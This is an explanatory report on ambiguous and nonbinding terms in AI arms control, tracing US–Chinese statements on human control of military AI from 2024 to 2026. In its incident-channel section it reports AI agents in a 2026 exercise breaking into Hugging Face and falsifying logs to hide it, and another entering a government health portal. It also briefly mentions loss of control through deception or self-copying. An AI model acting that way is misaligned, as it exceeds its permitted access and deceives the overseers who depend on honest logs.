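# Nonbinding and ambiguous provisions in AI arms control agreements

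## What an arms control agreement can leave open

In an arms control agreement, states commit to limit the weapons they develop, build, deploy or use. Governments have made such agreements since at least 1817. More recently they have tried to make them for military AI, whose uses range from sorting intelligence to operating weapons that select and attack targets. Rival states sometimes agree on limits without settling what the key words mean, without making the promise legally binding, or without any way to check it.

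Suppose two rival governments publish the sentence "Humans will stay in control of our missiles." An officer ordered to carry it out would not know what "control" requires. It might mean that a person picks each target, approves a target picked by a computer, or can call off an attack already under way. The sentence doesn't specify how long that person must have to think. Nor does it specify whether it covers the software that sorts satellite images and draws up the target list, or missiles that steer themselves for their last few seconds, as many older ones do. It also leaves open whether a breach would be illegal or only embarrassing, and it gives neither government the right to inspect the other's computers.

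### Legal force, terms, threshold and checking

An arms control agreement can leave open its legal force, meaning whether it creates obligations under international law. It can also leave open what its terms mean, the level of capability at which it starts to apply, and how the parties will check compliance. An open term is a word or threshold that the parties leave undefined or define differently.

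An arms control agreement can be strong in legal force, clarity or verification and weak in the others. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on verification, the means by which parties check one another's compliance. The score combines factors such as the number of checking mechanisms, the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections start automatically. The Biological Weapons Convention, a binding treaty, scored 18.82. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 48.82, not far below the 58.69 of START I, the US–Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear arms. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators made the Iran deal a political agreement rather than a treaty to avoid a ratification vote in the US Senate. Though not legally binding, the deal set precise numerical limits on uranium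 enrichment. Wan, Miars and colleagues chose the weights in their score themselves, so the decimals deserve little trust. It is easier to believe that the Iran deal ranks above the Biological Weapons Convention on verification, because the deal provided for inspectors and the convention does not.

A treaty can also be binding and fairly clear without setting a technical threshold. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but it sets no limit on a laser's power. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre count the ban as a success so far. They think the drafters avoided having to predict how lasers would develop by regulating the weapon's purpose rather than its specifications.

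Verification clauses can themselves be vague. Under Article IV.C of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, states that suspect a secret test should, where possible, first make "every effort" to clear the matter up among themselves. Open Nuclear Network (2024) doubts that states would agree on when this is possible or when they had made every effort. It also finds, from the negotiating history, that the wording hides different expectations.

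Negotiators sometimes leave gaps deliberately by using constructive ambiguity, which is vague wording that lets the parties accept a text while still disagreeing on a point in it. Diplomats usually credit the phrase to Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state who mediated between Egypt and Israel after their 1973 war. That November, the two sides agreed to discuss immediately "the question of the return to the October 22 positions" as part of an agreement on separating their forces. Egypt read this as a demand that Israel pull back to the October 22 lines, while Israel read it as a promise to negotiate a separation of forces without fixing a particular line. The talks continued, and neither government had to concede the point in public.

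Ambiguous wording lets the parties secure what they agree on and postpone the hard point, perhaps indefinitely. But each side can then claim that the other accepted its reading, and the dispute may return at a worse time, after one side has acted on its reading. Whether the ambiguity is worth this risk probably depends largely on how soon either side has a reason to act on the disputed point.

Other gaps are accidental. Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre point out that this rule technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at the Second Battle of Ypres. The rule was precise enough, but its drafters had only projectiles in mind.

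### The instruments and their legal effect

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". States can consent to a treaty by signature, by ratification (a formal act of confirmation, usually after approval at home) or by any other means they agree on. Once the treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith and cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so. A state that has signed a treaty but still has to ratify it must only avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. The United States made this clear for the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had signed but never ratified, when President Trump announced its withdrawal in April 2019.

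A political declaration is a written commitment by states that creates no legal obligation. Governments increasingly use such texts, and the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is trying to clarify how they differ from treaties. Its drafting committee provisionally adopted a set of draft conclusions in May 2026, and the committee's chair presented them the following month in a statement, Fife (2026), *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*. Under these conclusions, whether a text is binding depends on the common intention of the participants. A clause stating that the text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intention. The committee did not call such a clause conclusive, because other provisions, such as a procedure for settling disputes, might indicate that the participants intended to be bound. If a text has no such clause, lawyers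 must weigh its other features together, case by case, and a title such as "memorandum of understanding" does not settle the matter. The situation most likely to trouble rivals is one in which one government considers the text nonbinding and the other does not, and the committee left that for its later commentary.

The International Court of Justice has applied this kind of analysis in two cases cited by Forteau (2025) in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, one over the Aegean continental shelf and one between Bolivia and Chile. In both, the Court considered the agreements not legally binding but still took care to preserve their role. Some members of Fife's committee stressed that a nonbinding text can later serve as evidence of how states understand a treaty.

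An agreed statement is an interpretation that all parties to a treaty accept and record alongside it. If the parties make the statement when they conclude the treaty, it becomes part of the context for interpreting the treaty's terms. Interpreters must also take into account any statement the parties agree on later. In practice, a definition in an agreed statement therefore has much the same effect as one in the treaty itself.

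The effect of a unilateral statement depends on its subject. A government's statement of how it interprets a treaty becomes part of the treaty's context only if the other parties accept it as an instrument related to the treaty. Otherwise, the statement is good evidence of that government's view but does not bind the other parties.

A state can bind itself by a unilateral promise about its own future conduct. The International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006) sets out the conditions in its guiding principles. The state must make the declaration publicly and show a will to be bound. The speaker must have the authority to commit the state, which presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers have by virtue of their office. The terms must be clear and specific, and in case of doubt lawyers read the obligation narrowly. France met these conditions in 1974, when its president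 and ministers announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. They did so in a communiqué, a diplomatic note, a letter, a press conference and a speech at the UN. Any one of these statements alone might not have bound France, but the International Court of Justice considered them together and held that they did.

Few statements meet the conditions for a binding declaration so easily. In April 1995 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council gave assurances to states without nuclear weapons, which doubted that the assurances were binding. The Commission notes that the content of the statements supported those doubts. A president's promise that "humans will stay in control" would meet the condition on authority but could well fail the one on clear and specific terms. It would also create no duty for the rival, because a unilateral declaration binds other states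 only to the extent that they clearly accept it. A state cannot arbitrarily revoke a binding declaration. To judge whether a revocation is arbitrary, the Commission considers whether the declaration provides for revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

Parallel readouts give lawyers even less basis for deciding what was agreed. A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting. After a summit, each side may issue one in its own language, without both approving a single text. Under the Vienna Convention, if the parties authenticate a treaty in two languages, both versions carry equal authority and readers presume that the terms match. Where they do not, readers adopt the meaning that best reconciles them. This rule does not cover readouts, because the parties have not authenticated them. Small differences can matter even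 in official texts. UN Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967 called for Israeli withdrawal from "territories" in English and, in French, from "des territoires", which suggests all of them, and the two sides drew opposite conclusions. A spoken agreement can in principle bind states, since the convention leaves the legal force of unwritten agreements intact. In that case, a readout is one side's evidence of what the leaders agreed.

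Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or advance notice of missile launches, lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) describes them as easy to enter with little trust, lacking legal reinforcement, and revocable in protest at a rival's behaviour. This fits many of them, but the term describes what a measure does and doesn't specify its legal form. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Table of Arms Control, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Instruments and Regimes* lists both the 1963 US–Soviet memorandum on a hotline and the 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war as confidence-building measures. Some measures have lasted through very bad relations. *New Tools Are Needed* notes that Russia kept sharing information about missile launches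 with the United States after invading Ukraine.

Lamberth and Scharre doubt that legal status has much influence on whether an agreement succeeds. States broke binding rules on poison gas in the First World War, while the nonbinding Missile Technology Control Regime has had some success in limiting missile exports. The United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons even though they had no formal agreement. In their view, states comply because they fear the other side will respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre rely on James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. But they pick their own examples of nonbinding success and do not compare binding and nonbinding agreements systematically. They also report Morrow's finding that domestic institutions make democracies more likely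 to keep to a treaty even after an opponent has broken it, which somewhat weakens their argument.

### How readers interpret an undefined term

When a treaty does not define a word, Article 31 of the Vienna Convention directs readers to its ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also consider any later agreement between the parties about interpretation, and any later practice that shows they agree on it. A special meaning applies only if the parties intended it. If the result is still obscure or absurd, readers may turn to the negotiating record. The convention took effect in 1980 and does not apply to earlier treaties, such as the US–Soviet agreements of 1972, except where its rules were already general international law.

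These rules work best when the parties shared a meaning but failed to write it down. They are harder to apply to constructive ambiguity, because the parties never agreed on a special meaning and the negotiating record may only show that they disagreed. A court could still choose a reading, but where the parties have given no court or commission that power, each government applies the rules for itself and will tend to keep the reading it already held.

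### Why military AI attracts open texts

Much of the difficulty in verifying limits on AI comes from its being software. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one, and that a state could show inspectors permitted code and install a different version after they leave. Inspection would also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit. Negotiators have less reason to argue over the wording of a precise limit if they see no way to check it.

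AI also has many civilian uses, so a limit on the technology itself would affect far more than armies. Lamberth and Scharre compare a "No AI" rule to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". Shoker and colleagues add that other states can infer little about an owner's intentions from its possession of a general-purpose model. The technology also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, so a detailed threshold may be out of date before it takes effect. Governments that are unsure how useful a system will be tend to keep the option of using it.

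States have no common definition of AI, and Shoker and colleagues describe autonomy as a spectrum without a consensus definition. An autonomous weapon system is commonly understood as a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, but a rule limited to such weapons would not cover other military AI that can be just as deadly. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, gives the example of a Tomahawk missile that destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. The paper cites a Military Times investigation that traced the likely cause to the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-driven intelligence platform, which had processed old data listing the school as a military compound. If that account is right, the software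 helped people choose the target but did not launch the missile, so both sides of an argument over "human control" could cite the case as support.

Broad wording avoids these problems during negotiations but creates others afterwards. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances, partly because rivals can coordinate more easily on a simple rule. The US–Soviet treaties had complicated rules and worked for a time, but they limited only two countries' weapons, and in peacetime. States might base a simple rule for AI on something visible, for example by banning all small armed drones, whatever software they run, but that would also forbid drones that nobody objects to.

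### The Uppsala count of 128 agreements

Texts without any means of checking are common in arms control as a whole. Researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden maintain a database of agreements going back to 1817. They released it in June 2024 and extended it a year later, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In 2026 Wan, Tefera and colleagues used it to sort 128 agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021, into four levels of oversight:

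- verified compliance, where an independent body has access rights and can confirm what states report
- demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports
- consultation, where parties can raise concerns but have no binding mechanism for resolving them
- no oversight at all

The last group is the largest, with nearly 40% of the agreements. The analysis also shows that states concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the US–Russian New START treaty, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan, Tefera and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and that this moment has passed.

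The count gives only a rough picture. It came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026. One heading reads "40% of All Regulated Weapons Have No Oversight", but the authors counted agreements, and a single agreement may cover one weapon or dozens. They refer to 128 treaties, although the database includes the Iran deal, which is not a treaty. They also apply their top category, independent inspection, more loosely than they define it. They include the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, whereas Lamberth and Scharre note that the parties to SALT relied on their own intelligence. The later US–Soviet missile treaties did have inspections, which the two parties carried out on each other.

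Another problem with the 40% figure is that it pools two centuries, including decades when no state had satellites or an inspection agency to rely on. It also measures what the texts provide for, so it cannot show whether states complied with the agreements that lacked oversight. Some verification-light agreements, meaning those with no inspections and little or no agreed monitoring, may have worked well because the parties could watch each other anyway or did not want to cheat. The explanation based on trust and vulnerability fits the dates, but the analysis does not test it against others, such as the possibility that the end of the Cold War left states with unusually many issues to settle in one decade.

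### Four questions about each agreement

Only the history of particular agreements can show whether open texts restrain anyone, and four questions make those histories comparable.

A coalition can produce a clear and binding treaty by leaving out the rival states that matter most. The United States, Russia and China are not among the 111 signatories of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Wan, Tefera and colleagues argue that the convention has nonetheless damaged the reputations of states that use the weapons, though they don't measure the damage.

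Governments often promise what they already intended to do, and Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. A state that keeps its word may therefore have given up nothing. More useful evidence that an agreement changed a state's conduct is that the state cancelled a programme, withdrew a weapon or abandoned a practice that it would probably have continued otherwise.

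A term whose meaning is left open may cause no dispute for decades, or it may give one party a lawful-sounding excuse for conduct that the other resents. How the parties handle a dispute matters as much as whether they have one, since a standing forum for complaints can keep a disagreement over wording from ending the agreement.

Supporters of soft agreements often present them as a first step toward firmer ones, and Lamberth and Scharre find that new rules frequently build on earlier ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a reason for caution. Signing is an easy way to signal to an international audience, while ratification needs support at home, and across the 128 agreements they studied, the design of a text was a very weak predictor of whether signatories went on to ratify it.

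## US and Chinese statements on human control of military AI, 2024 to 2026

Most of what the United States and China have jointly said about human control of AI came out of four summits between November 2024 and November 2026. After the first summit, both governments published the same sentence, which concerned only nuclear weapons. After the latest, in Shenzhen, a US cabinet member described a much wider understanding on military AI, but no joint text records it, and China's published account of the meeting does not mention military AI.

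### The decision to use nuclear weapons, November 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) cites four people who attended as saying that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Two years later the two sides had not held a second round, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識 中國外交部：將與美展開AI議題政府對話*.

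When the US and Chinese leaders met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the statement from the two governments' readouts. *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CCTV, also attributes both points to both leaders.

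The sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them. If software analyzes satellite data, reports that an attack is under way and offers a president three ways to respond, and the president picks one, a human has made that decision, even though software supplied nearly everything the president knew. The Los Angeles Times describes the accord as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which goes well beyond the published text. That description is also hard to reconcile with American practice. In March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret huge streams of data.

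The United States had already accepted broader wording in a 2022 UN working paper, in which it, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would cover the software in the example above. The United States repeated the wording in a 2026 report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The sentence it shares with China is narrower than this commitment, so Washington gave up nothing by agreeing to it. China may have conceded more, since its delegation in Geneva had shown so little interest in the subject. Sullivan called the accord "a breaking of the seal". But the statement contains no evidence that China had planned to let software launch nuclear weapons.

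Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, considers the principle necessary but clearly insufficient. People under stress tend to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement (automation bias), and the main nuclear powers have held no sustained talks on how they apply the principle. Kimball would also have governments physically disconnect early-warning AI from launch authority and bar AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans. An engineer could more easily build to these rules than to "human control over the decision".

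In resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish national policies on AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems. The policies should affirm that these systems will remain under human control and will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and should put that principle into practice. The request covers whole systems as well as the final decision, but a General Assembly resolution of this kind is only a recommendation.

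### "Strategic stability" in Beijing, May 2026

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. That changed in the spring of 2026, when the American company Anthropic gave Mythos, a model that officials and the industry saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon, a limited release. Lizzi Lee, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, writes that Beijing at first suspected hype but later worried that American firms would keep such tools from China while Chinese networks remained exposed to them.

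Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Global Times, *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who became the main US spokesman on the subject, said the aim was a set of best practices that would keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors. Neither the announcement nor Bessent's description covered how the two countries' armed forces use AI.

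The summit's main phrase was "constructive strategic stability", which both governments used, in the same or similar words, to describe their whole relationship. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compares the readouts and calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". The White House linked the phrase to trade deals and to a "cornerstone" pair of boards on trade and investment. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, defined it politically, as competition within proper limits and American respect for China's "core interests", above all Taiwan, which the White House fact sheet did not mention.

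Arms control specialists use "strategic stability" more narrowly. A glossary by American experts (Brookings 2024) defines it as an impermanent condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force. A country that sold weapons to Taiwan, for example, could satisfy this definition while violating China's.

The US wording has since moved a little toward China's. In May the White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September it was using "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and in November Xinhua, China's state news agency, presented the three words as a new meaning that the leaders had given the relationship. Of the three, "respect" is the word Beijing can most easily invoke to defend its core interests.

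China treats the AI dialogue as part of that relationship, as its foreign ministry said on 28 September in remarks carried by etnet's *中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通*. If Beijing decides that Washington has violated strategic stability over Taiwan, it could cite that as a reason to suspend the AI talks. It suspended arms control talks on those grounds in July 2024, after American weapons sales to Taiwan.

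### The Washington summit, September 2026

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York shortly before Xi's state visit in September. The United States proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents. Trump then wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". Both remarks appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

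The two governments announced nearly the same practical steps. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents". China's foreign ministry listed a dialogue in November and an incident channel among eight points of consensus. It also said that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That memorandum may matter more for military AI than the AI dialogue does, because it connects the people who would have to explain an incident such as a stray drone.

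Xinhua's readout of the September 2026 talks, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), reported Xi as saying that humans must keep *guankong* (a word that means management as well as control) over AI technology. An article on the summit in War on the Rocks (2026) says this line echoes the 2024 nuclear statement. But in 2024 both governments wrote that "the two leaders" affirmed human control, whereas in 2026 Xinhua attributed the line to Xi alone and reported Trump as saying only that the countries should keep talking about AI and cooperate more.

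Two days after the talks, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to slow American progress. That remark would have been hard to reconcile with an American promise to limit military AI.

### "Super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence"

The two governments use different names for the technology they are discussing. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" implies that the intelligence is fake. Three days before the White House talks, Bessent was still calling the new forum the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue", but the fact sheet used "super intelligence" throughout. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order directing the US government to adopt the new name.

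The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed on using the term, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese foreign ministry responded that China "respects the US side's wording", which Mint notes neither accepts nor denies Trump's account. China's official reports have generally followed each leader's own wording. In September, Xinhua used *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, when reporting Trump's remarks. In November, it used *chaoji zhineng*, super intelligence, for Trump's remarks but still used *rengong zhineng* for Xi's in the same report.

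Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" (SI) for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, an article by the US government's broadcaster, Voice of America, uses SI for the AI that armies already have, but also quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on a future "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter" than humans. A government looking for a loophole could say that a promise about SI covers only systems like the one Wang has in mind, not its targeting software. The risk is small for now because the Trump administration plainly uses the term to mean all AI. It would grow if a later administration dropped the term and somebody had to interpret an old promise.

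### The Shenzhen understanding, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on the afternoon of 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump had just told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*).

The American account of an agreement on military AI comes from a CNBC television interview with Bessent on 20 November, which Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He later stated the rule as "no major military operation should be launched without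 a human being involved".

Bessent's three phrasings describe different rules. The first applies to every military decision. The second forbids autonomy only in major actions. The third covers only the launch of a major operation, so it would not limit what software decides after the operation begins. Bessent was speaking on television and may have meant the same thing by all three, but with no text behind the interview, nobody can tell which version the presidents accepted.

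Trump was even vaguer, telling NBC that he and Xi agreed guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to *Τραμπ*, a HuffPost Greece report based on Reuters.

China's account appeared on the day of the meeting. The Xinhua reporters Yang and Wang (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, report Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The sentence comes at the end of a passage on trade, drugs, deportations and telephone fraud, and contains nothing about weapons or armed forces. The reporters say the two sides agreed on a plan of action for "constructive strategic stability", which the governments have yet to write, but they do not present the line on human control as agreed. Global Times'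 English summary, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), also attributes that line to Xi alone.

No joint text on military AI exists. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. The public record therefore consists of a Chinese readout about AI in general, an American interview about military AI, and a remark by Trump about guardrails. In Lima, by comparison, both governments had endorsed the same sentence.

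The mismatch has at least two possible explanations. Xi may have accepted a point about military decisions that Beijing preferred not to publish, or Bessent may have heard Xi's usual line about human control and given it a military meaning. The second seems slightly more likely, because Xi had used almost the same words in September without mentioning armed forces, and because Xinhua links those words to safety risks. In either case, the understanding would be hard to invoke later, since a treasury secretary cannot commit a state by virtue of office and the terms are unclear.

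### Four systems under the Shenzhen wording

On a strict reading of Bessent's words, a person must take part in every military decision that software makes, with enough time and information to say no. On a loose reading, a person only has to order each major operation.

| System | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Drone swarm.** A commander sends 200 drones to destroy radars in a set area, and software picks each radar. | A person must take part in choosing every radar. | The commander's launch order is enough. |
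| **Automatic missile defence.** A ship's system fires at incoming missiles within seconds. | A person must take part in every interception, which rules out the automatic mode. | Not covered, because shooting down a missile is not a major operation. |
| **Targeting aid.** Software ranks buildings to bomb, and an officer approves each one in 20 seconds. | The officer needs enough time and information to reject a target. | The officer's approval is enough. |
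| **Early-warning system.** Software reports that enemy missiles are on their way. | A person must check the warning against the raw data before anyone acts on it. | Not covered, because the software launches nothing. |

Under the loose reading, none of these systems would have to change. That reading also covers only "major" attacks. If the commander sends six drones at a patrol boat instead of 200 at an air-defence network, the attack may not count as major, and software could then give even the launch order. A long series of small attacks raises the same problem, since no single one need be major.

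The strict reading would rule out automatic naval defences, which navies want because people are too slow to approve each shot. Neither government is likely to have given these up in a conversation that it did not write down, so Bessent's "any military decisions" is probably not meant literally. Either government could also argue that a defence system running on fixed rules is not AI.

The targeting aid is the hardest case because a person is plainly involved, as people apparently were in the Minab strike. An officer who takes 20 seconds to approve a building as a target counts as "involved" but may know nothing about the building except what is on the screen.

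A recent near miss illustrates the early-warning case. According to CCTV, CNN reported in September 2026 that US forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that it carried nuclear material. Shortly before the planned boarding, an officer checked the report and found that an analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. War on the Rocks describes what seems to be the same episode as one that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. The officer's check prevented the boarding, which is a good argument for human involvement, but the analyst and everyone preparing to board were involved too. If the officer had not checked the report, the operation would have gone ahead and still fully complied with the loose reading.

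Applying Xinhua's phrase "under human control" to the four systems gives different results. A swarm that its commander can recall at any time is arguably under human control, even if nobody takes part in choosing the radars. The officer with 20 seconds takes part in every decision but has rather little control. The Chinese phrase can also mean only that the government keeps overall control of the technology, in which case all four systems meet the standard. Neither government's wording is simply a weaker version of the other's, so a later negotiator could not combine them by taking the stricter one.

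Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must remain with people, commanders under pressure in wartime may come to rely on AI recommendations. Liao added that China's armed forces want AI partly to decide faster than an opponent, which is also the use that leaves people the least time to make their own judgments.

### The parallel glossaries

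American and Chinese experts have been working on the vocabulary since before any of these summits. In 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Both teams found that they needed to know what the other meant by its terms, so each wrote its own glossary rather than negotiating a common one. Brookings published the first American list in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026. The Chinese experts have published their entries separately.

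Some of the American definitions would help with the cases above. The entry for meaningful human control, a proposed standard that no agreed text defines, has three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the action is lawful; and designers have tested the weapon, and its users are trained to control it. An officer who approves a strike on a building in 20 seconds, knowing only the building's rank on a list, would not meet the second requirement. The swarm's commander might meet the standard if the drones could attack only radars and the area contained no civilians.

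A separate entry covers "loss of control", which occurs when people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, perhaps because it deceives them or copies itself. Xi's statement in Shenzhen, which Xinhua links to safety risks, fits this meaning at least as well as the military one. Two officials could therefore agree on "human control" while one is thinking about who fires a missile and the other about whether a model can escape from its developer.

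The glossaries only partly close the gap. The American list does not define "major military action" or what it means for a human to be "involved", the words on which Bessent's account depends. Parallel lists also expose disagreements without settling them. A large one concerns autonomous weapons, which China defines much more narrowly at the UN than the Pentagon does. Most importantly, the lists are not binding. Brookings states that its definitions are not official and that government policy will supersede them. An agreed statement would give such definitions legal effect, but the two governments would first need a treaty to attach it to.

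### The three-power declaration

Trump and Xi did agree to a shared text in Shenzhen on the same day, when they met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a "peace declaration". In it they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made famous in 1985. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that they also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, with no timetable. The declaration also covered UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials before international courts.

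Neither this account nor am730's Chinese-language summary, *中俄美元首會面後發表和平宣言*, lists a commitment on AI or any way to check compliance. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

None of the three leaders can later deny the words of a shared text, which is a clear advantage over the AI understanding. But the text restrains them no more than the interview does, because it contains no limits. The declaration could also easily have repeated the 2024 sentence on human control of nuclear decisions. Russia said in its report for the 2026 review conference that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, so it had little reason to object. The leaders may not have thought of it, or they may have wanted a document with nothing to argue about.

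### Whether the incident channel works

The best available evidence indicates that the channel was not working in mid-November 2026. In early October, CCTV broadcast a remark by Kevin Rudd, global president of the Asia Society, that as far as he knew it had already begun operating. Later and better-placed sources contradict this. Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). People briefed on the preparations then told Reuters that it was not yet operational and that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, as VOA (2026) relayed days before the Shenzhen meeting. The leaders were due to work out the details in Shenzhen. Xinhua's readout does not mention the channel, and there is no confirmation that it has since opened.

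The US and Chinese governments must decide what counts as an AI incident, which is harder than setting up a telephone line. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* proposed different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

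These thresholds could give different results for real incidents. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. That would probably meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. Another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal, which might not meet Triolo's threshold because the portal is in neither the US nor China. Triolo also pointed out that neither government can report incidents it does not know about, so each would first need a domestic rule requiring its AI companies to disclose serious ones.

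Military incidents would also be difficult to report, because a government would have to admit that one of its weapons had malfunctioned and perhaps reveal how. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command and control. The plans made public so far do not specify whether such a message would go through the AI channel or the military one.

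It is also unclear whether the November dialogue took place, because the White House's September promise of a "next exchange" by November was ambiguous. The Korea Times took the phrase to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi did discuss AI there, so on that reading the governments kept the promise. The phrase could also mean a working session between officials, with an agenda and technical staff, but neither Xinhua's readout nor Bessent's reported remarks mention one.

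### Confidence-building without a limit

The case for these arrangements rests mostly on Cold War experience. War on the Rocks recommends judging them as confidence-building measures and cites the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the United States used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. The two governments added risk reduction centres in 1987 and extended their work to cyber incidents in 2013. In October 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the US election. Routine contact can also give early warning, because a rival who suddenly stops behaving as expected may be preparing something.

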